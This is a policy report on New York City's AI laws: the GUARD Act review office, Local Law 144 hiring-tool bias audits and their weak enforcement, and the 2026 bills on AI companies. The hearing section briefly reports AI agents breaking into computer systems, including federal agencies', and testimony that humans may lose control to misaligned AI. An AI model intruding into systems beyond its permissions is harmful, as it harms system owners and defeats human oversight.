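The Council tried to fix this problem of timing with three bills that it calls the Guaranteeing Unbiased AI Regulation and Disclosure (GUARD) Act. The committee approved the bill for a review office 4 to 0 on November 25, 2025, and the full Council passed it 48 to 0 the same day, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024). The other two bills also passed unanimously that day. intro.nyc's *Local Laws of 2025* gives their numbers as laws:

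- Int. 199-A, now Local Law 188 of 2025, creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. The office must analyze agencies' tools, assess risks before agencies deploy them, take complaints from the public and carry out corrective action.
- Int. 926-A, now Local Law 193, requires the office to set minimum standards for agencies that develop, buy or use AI that affects the public.
- Int. 1024-A, now Local Law 195, requires the office to publish a list of every AI system it has assessed before deployment.

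A pre-deployment assessment examines the risks of an agency's intended use of a tool while the agency can still change its plans. Under Local Law 35 alone, the public can wait more than a year to learn about a new tool. For example, OTI began using its camera-alert software in January 2025, but the report listing it came out in March 2026.

The New York City Council says the standards will cover fairness testing, privacy, transparency and independent evaluation. These are the main things missing from the ACS entry. The Council also expects the new office to take over the Local Law 35 reports, which would let the same staff compare what agencies report with what they submit for review.

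OTI had opposed the review office at the 2024 hearing, which the bill then called an office of "algorithmic data integrity." Foard argued that the bill might "unintentionally dismantle" the staffing arrangements for Local Law 35 and the risk-assessment process OTI was developing under the action plan, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Feedback on Introduction 199* (2024). He also warned that the office would take over some of the work of the city's Commission on Human Rights, which investigates discrimination. OTI objected less to a public list of tools and generally agreed with its aims.

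Gutiérrez, who sponsored the bill, asked Foard exactly what it would dismantle and pointed out that Adams had supported a similar bill at the state level (citymeetings.nyc, *Discussion of Intro 199*, 2024). Julie Menin, who sponsored the standards bill, pressed Foard on why the city still had no rules for fair and responsible use. A year later, Gutiérrez dismissed the action plan as "words on a page." Legendre disputed this, citing the expert panel, the guidance and the public listening sessions.

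OTI's point about the Commission on Human Rights was reasonable, because two agencies that investigate the same complaint can interfere with each other. Its other objection was weaker, because OTI was still developing its risk assessments a year after the action plan came out, and Foard couldn't tell the committee whether the assessments would let OTI stop an agency from using a bad tool. The Council could give that work to the new office without losing much.

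Some advocates thought the bills were too vague. Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, noted that they did not specify what the standards should be or what an audit should examine. John Paul Farmer, a chief technology officer under de Blasio, worried about whether reviews would be fast enough for agencies and whether low-risk experiments would get easier treatment. The office will have to settle both questions, and the answers will depend largely on who runs it and how many people work there.

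The Council describes the office as independent, but the mayor's administration is responsible for setting it up and was due to do so by June 2026. Over the summer, City Hall said the work was moving ahead and the budget included six positions. By the time of DiNapoli's follow-up, it had announced nothing more about the office's work or plans. Gutiérrez had warned when the bills passed that oversight would mean little without "real staff." Six people would be a small staff to review new tools across dozens of agencies, write standards and handle complaints.

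Two other laws deal with city workers. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25 of 2026* (2026) requires OTI to study how algorithmic tools and hiring software affect city employees. OTI must report within three months of finishing the study, but the law sets no deadline for the study itself. Since December 19, 2025, New York State's LOADinG Act has barred local governments from using AI to displace their employees, according to *Protecting Local Government Employees from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide from CSEA, a public employees' union.

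## Outside testing of private companies' AI, from hiring tools to the 2026 bills

Four years before it voted to create a review office for agencies' software, the Council required private employers to have some of their software tested. Local Law 144 of 2021 covers automated employment decision tools (AEDTs), which score, classify or recommend candidates and substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring or promotion. Programs that rank résumés or grade recorded interviews can qualify. The law was one of the first in the world to mandate an independent bias audit of any algorithmic system, according to Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*.

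### The 2020 bill and its critics

Local Law 144 started as Int. 1894, on which the Committee on Technology held a hearing in November 2020. The original bill put most of the burden on vendors, who could sell a hiring tool in the city only if it had undergone a bias audit in the past year and the price included further yearly audits. Employers only had to tell candidates that they had used a tool, within 30 days of using it.

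Some civil rights groups opposed the bill even though they wanted to curb discrimination in hiring. They feared that an employer could cite a weak audit as proof of fairness while still using a tool that screened people out unfairly. Their worry was reasonable because the bill did not specify what result was good enough. The best argument for the bill was that the public had no test results, so even a crude audit would give applicants and regulators a starting point.

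The Council's amendments required employers to notify candidates before using a tool, which gives a disabled applicant time to ask for an accommodation. But they also narrowed the audit, which was originally supposed to predict whether a tool complied with the city's ban on employment discrimination. That ban covers age, disability and many other characteristics, while the final bill requires comparisons only by sex, race and ethnicity. The final bill also makes the employer responsible for the audit, although the vendor usually knows far more about how the tool works. The Council passed the bill 38 to 4 in November 2021, and it became law a month later without the mayor's signature.

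### What employers must do

An employer may use an AEDT only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the findings and notify candidates about the tool, as Hoodline (2026) explains. The notice must reach candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before the employer uses the tool, and must list the qualifications or characteristics that the tool will assess. It must also explain how to request an alternative selection process, though the rules do not require the employer to offer one.

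The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, can seek up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, as is each failure to notify a candidate. Using an unaudited tool for 30 days could therefore cost an employer up to $44,000, and an employer that screened thousands of applicants without notifying them could owe millions. These fines are large enough to matter if DCWP finds the violations.

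The law was due to take effect on January 1, 2023, but DCWP was still writing the rules. It published two drafts, postponed enforcement twice, and began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023.

### How the rules narrowed the law

The statute covers a tool that "substantially assists" a decision. Read naturally, that would include a score that a recruiter relies on heavily along with other information. DCWP's rules are much narrower. A tool counts only if the employer does one of three things with its output:

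- relies on it alone
- gives it more weight than any other single factor
- uses it to overrule a conclusion reached from other factors, including human judgment.

If an employer gives a tool's score 40 percent of the weight in a decision, and an interview and a work sample 30 percent each, the law covers the tool. If the employer cuts the score to 30 percent and raises the other two to 35 percent each, the law no longer covers the tool, even though the score will still decide many close cases. Most employers don't assign exact weights. A hiring manager who sees a ranking and then reads the résumés may not know how much the ranking mattered, so the employer can easily conclude that it wasn't the main factor.

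The rules also cover only tools for which a computer helps choose the inputs or how much each one counts. The law therefore doesn't cover a filter that rejects every applicant without a college degree if a person chose that criterion. The city's list of agency tools has a similar gap because it leaves out software that applies fixed rules.

### What the audit measures

The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 30 of 150 women, the men's rate is 30 percent and the women's is 20 percent, so the women's impact ratio is 20 divided by 30, or 0.67. Auditors calculate ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these, such as Black women. The combinations matter because a tool can select women overall and Black applicants overall at reasonable rates and still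 reject an unusual number of Black women.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio that a tool must meet. A ratio of 0.67 would be a warning sign under the four-fifths rule, but the employer can publish it and keep using the tool. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, and a rejected applicant could use the published figure as evidence in a lawsuit. An employer with a bad result therefore has a reason to decide that Local Law 144 doesn't cover its tool.

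Many tools give each candidate a score instead of selecting or rejecting anyone. DCWP's first draft would have compared groups' average scores. The final rule compares the share of each group that scores above the sample's median. This keeps a few extreme scores from distorting the result, but it can miss serious bias among the candidates most likely to get the job.

If two groups of 100 candidates each have 50 people scoring above the median, both have a scoring rate of 50 percent and the impact ratio is 1. But the 20 highest scores could all belong to the first group. An employer that interviews only the top 20 would then interview 20 percent of the first group and nobody from the second, for an impact ratio of zero. An auditor could catch this by comparing the groups at the employer's actual cutoff.

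Data quality is another problem. Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and auditors can leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data. An employer can sometimes rely on an audit that uses other employers' data, which may show little about how the tool treats that employer's applicants. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list demographic inclusiveness and data reliability among the law's main difficulties in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They work for Eticas.ai, an auditing company that sells help with these problems, but they have also analyzed audits that other firms did under the law.

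Two competent auditors could also reach different results for the same tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not specify how an auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An auditor can exclude data from particular periods, as long as the choice is public.

### Few audits, and no way to count the missing ones

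Soon after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 employers (about 5 percent) had posted audits and 13 (about 3 percent) had posted notices to candidates.

These figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use hiring software, and others may use it in a way that DCWP's definition excludes. An employer can decide whether it is exempt without telling anyone or giving a reason. Outsiders therefore cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." The study is better evidence of a flaw in the law than of how many employers are violating it.

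Nearly all of the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. That might mean most hiring tools are fair by this measure, but employers with good results also have more reason to publish them. With 18 audits from 391 employers, nobody can tell how much of the pattern comes from selective publication.

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024), which covers the auditors' side. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and from the vendors that built the tools. The interviewees disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. DCWP's rules exclude anyone who helped develop the tool or has a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but the company being audited can still choose and pay the auditor. Groves and colleagues concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing system, partly because an employer can keep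 using a biased tool after publishing the audit result.

### The State Comptroller's 2025 audit

DCWP had powers that the student investigators lacked, including the power to demand records. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's elected auditor, published an audit of the department's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The auditors called the enforcement "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

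DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. Some of the 17 might be lawful on closer investigation, since the same vague definitions apply. But a few borderline cases can't explain so large a gap, which shows that DCWP could have found much more without any change to the law.

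The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years, and the auditors found reasons to doubt that this meant applicants were satisfied. When they made 12 test calls to the city's 311 line, operators routed only three correctly. DCWP also had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the comptroller's summary on 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The worst violations are the least likely to produce a complaint, because applicants who never receive a notice are unlikely to know they have anything to complain about.

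DCWP agreed to most of the recommendations, which included better routing of complaints, staff training, written procedures and more proactive reviews. The proactive reviews matter most because they don't depend on an applicant discovering a hidden tool.

The department has since become more aggressive overall. Sam Levine, its commissioner since early 2026, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and Mayor Mamdani has given him more money, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The new division could help DCWP with the technical side of bias audits, but the department's early initiatives on junk fees, subscriptions and pricing will compete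 for its time.

A bill from Council Member Julie Won, Int. 919 of 2026, would create an office of AI oversight within DCWP. The office would run an online portal for complaints that a company has used AI to violate consumer protection laws, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026). A portal would avoid the 311 problem, but it would not help applicants who don't know that software rejected them.

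California regulators have increased their scrutiny of AI hiring tools, as PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes. Colorado, however, weakened its broader AI law after the federal government sued.

### The 2026 bills on AI companies

On September 25, 2026, Council Speaker Julie Menin announced a package of bills that would regulate AI companies themselves. AI systems sold in the city would need outside validation and a "kill switch" to shut them down. Whistleblowers who reported violations could receive payment, and New Yorkers could sue AI companies over harm from jailbroken tools, whose safeguards someone has bypassed. Menin argued that the city regulates "everything from barber shops to nail salons" but hardly regulates AI (Gioino, 2026, *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*).

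The Council considered ten bills, Int. 2599 to 2606, 161 and 504. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a national business group, commented on most of them in testimony by Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*. Its descriptions give an idea of the range:

- Int. 2602 would require third-party validation before anyone could market, sell or deploy an AI system.
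- Int. 2599 and 2603 contain requirements for chatbots and disclosure.
- Int. 2600 and 2605 would create the right to sue and the whistleblower rewards.
- Int. 2601 and 504 deal with the reporting of AI incidents and with harmful deepfakes.

The package also includes emergency planning and protection for workers who report dangers to the public.

Like the original hiring bill of 2020, Int. 2602 would make testing a condition of sale. It would be much stronger than Local Law 144, which lets an employer publish a poor result and keep using the tool. But it would need a clear standard for passing, which the hiring law lacks. A kill switch would also work better for models that run on a company's own computers, because the company generally can't shut down copies that customers have downloaded.

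#### The hearing of October 5

The Council heard the bills in its first Committee of the Whole since 2022, with all 51 members sitting as one committee. The hearing lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. Chen (2026) reported in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that the hearing followed a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into computer systems, including those of federal agencies.

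Former employees of AI companies spoke first. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, called the industry's approach "extremely reckless" and said humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on its current path. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, argued that misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with what people want, could be a greater threat than China's rapid progress. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that union leaders and Levine also testified.

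The Council had invited the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. The first four sent other representatives, who answered questions under oath. Menin asked them how likely a catastrophe was and whether they had liability insurance for one. None could estimate the risk numerically or confirm that they had the insurance, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC, a privacy group that testified. The lack of an estimate is understandable, because nobody has a reliable way to calculate one. The answer about insurance is more useful to the Council, since a right to sue is worth less if the company cannot pay for the damage.

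EPIC urged the Council to address the harms AI is already causing New Yorkers. Local Law 144 deals with one of them, and the city could enforce it better without waiting for the new bills.

#### The objections and the state's RAISE Act

The Chamber supported the emergency planning and the protections for workers who report dangers, but opposed the right to sue and the whistleblower rewards, which it said could encourage speculative lawsuits. It also objected that Int. 2602 would work as an approval system for ordinary software and that companies could not estimate the cost of meeting standards that did not yet exist. AlleyWatch's *Should AI Be Regulated City by City?* (2026) argues that a city permit system would hit startups hardest.

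The Chamber represents companies that would have to comply, but Local Law 144 supports its point about standards, because vague terms made that law easier to avoid and harder to enforce. The Council could answer the objection by defining high-risk uses and the tests for them before the validation requirement takes effect. The case against the right to sue is weaker, because DCWP's record on hiring tools shows the risk of depending on one agency to find violations.

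The Chamber also asked whether the city needed these bills now that New York State has the RAISE Act, a law on transparency and safety for developers of the most advanced AI models. A state law of March 2026 sets transparency requirements for developers and creates an office to oversee their reporting, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. The city bills overlap most with state law on incident reporting, where a company might have to report the same failure to both the city and the state. Int. 2602 overlaps less, since it would apply to many more products and require validation before a sale.

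The state may move into validation too. In May 2026, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who had proposed a state version of the city's algorithm task force in 2019, introduced a bill on third-party checks of whether AI developers comply with the state's safety requirements. The bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would bar a large developer's affiliates from acting as its verifier. If the city and state accepted the same tests, that would resolve much of the complaint about conflicting rules.

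In mid-October Council members were still weighing how to regulate AI, according to The Chief's *Bill would study effects of AI on public-sector workers*. They passed the surveillance-pricing ban in November, but the package on AI companies was still before the Council in early December.
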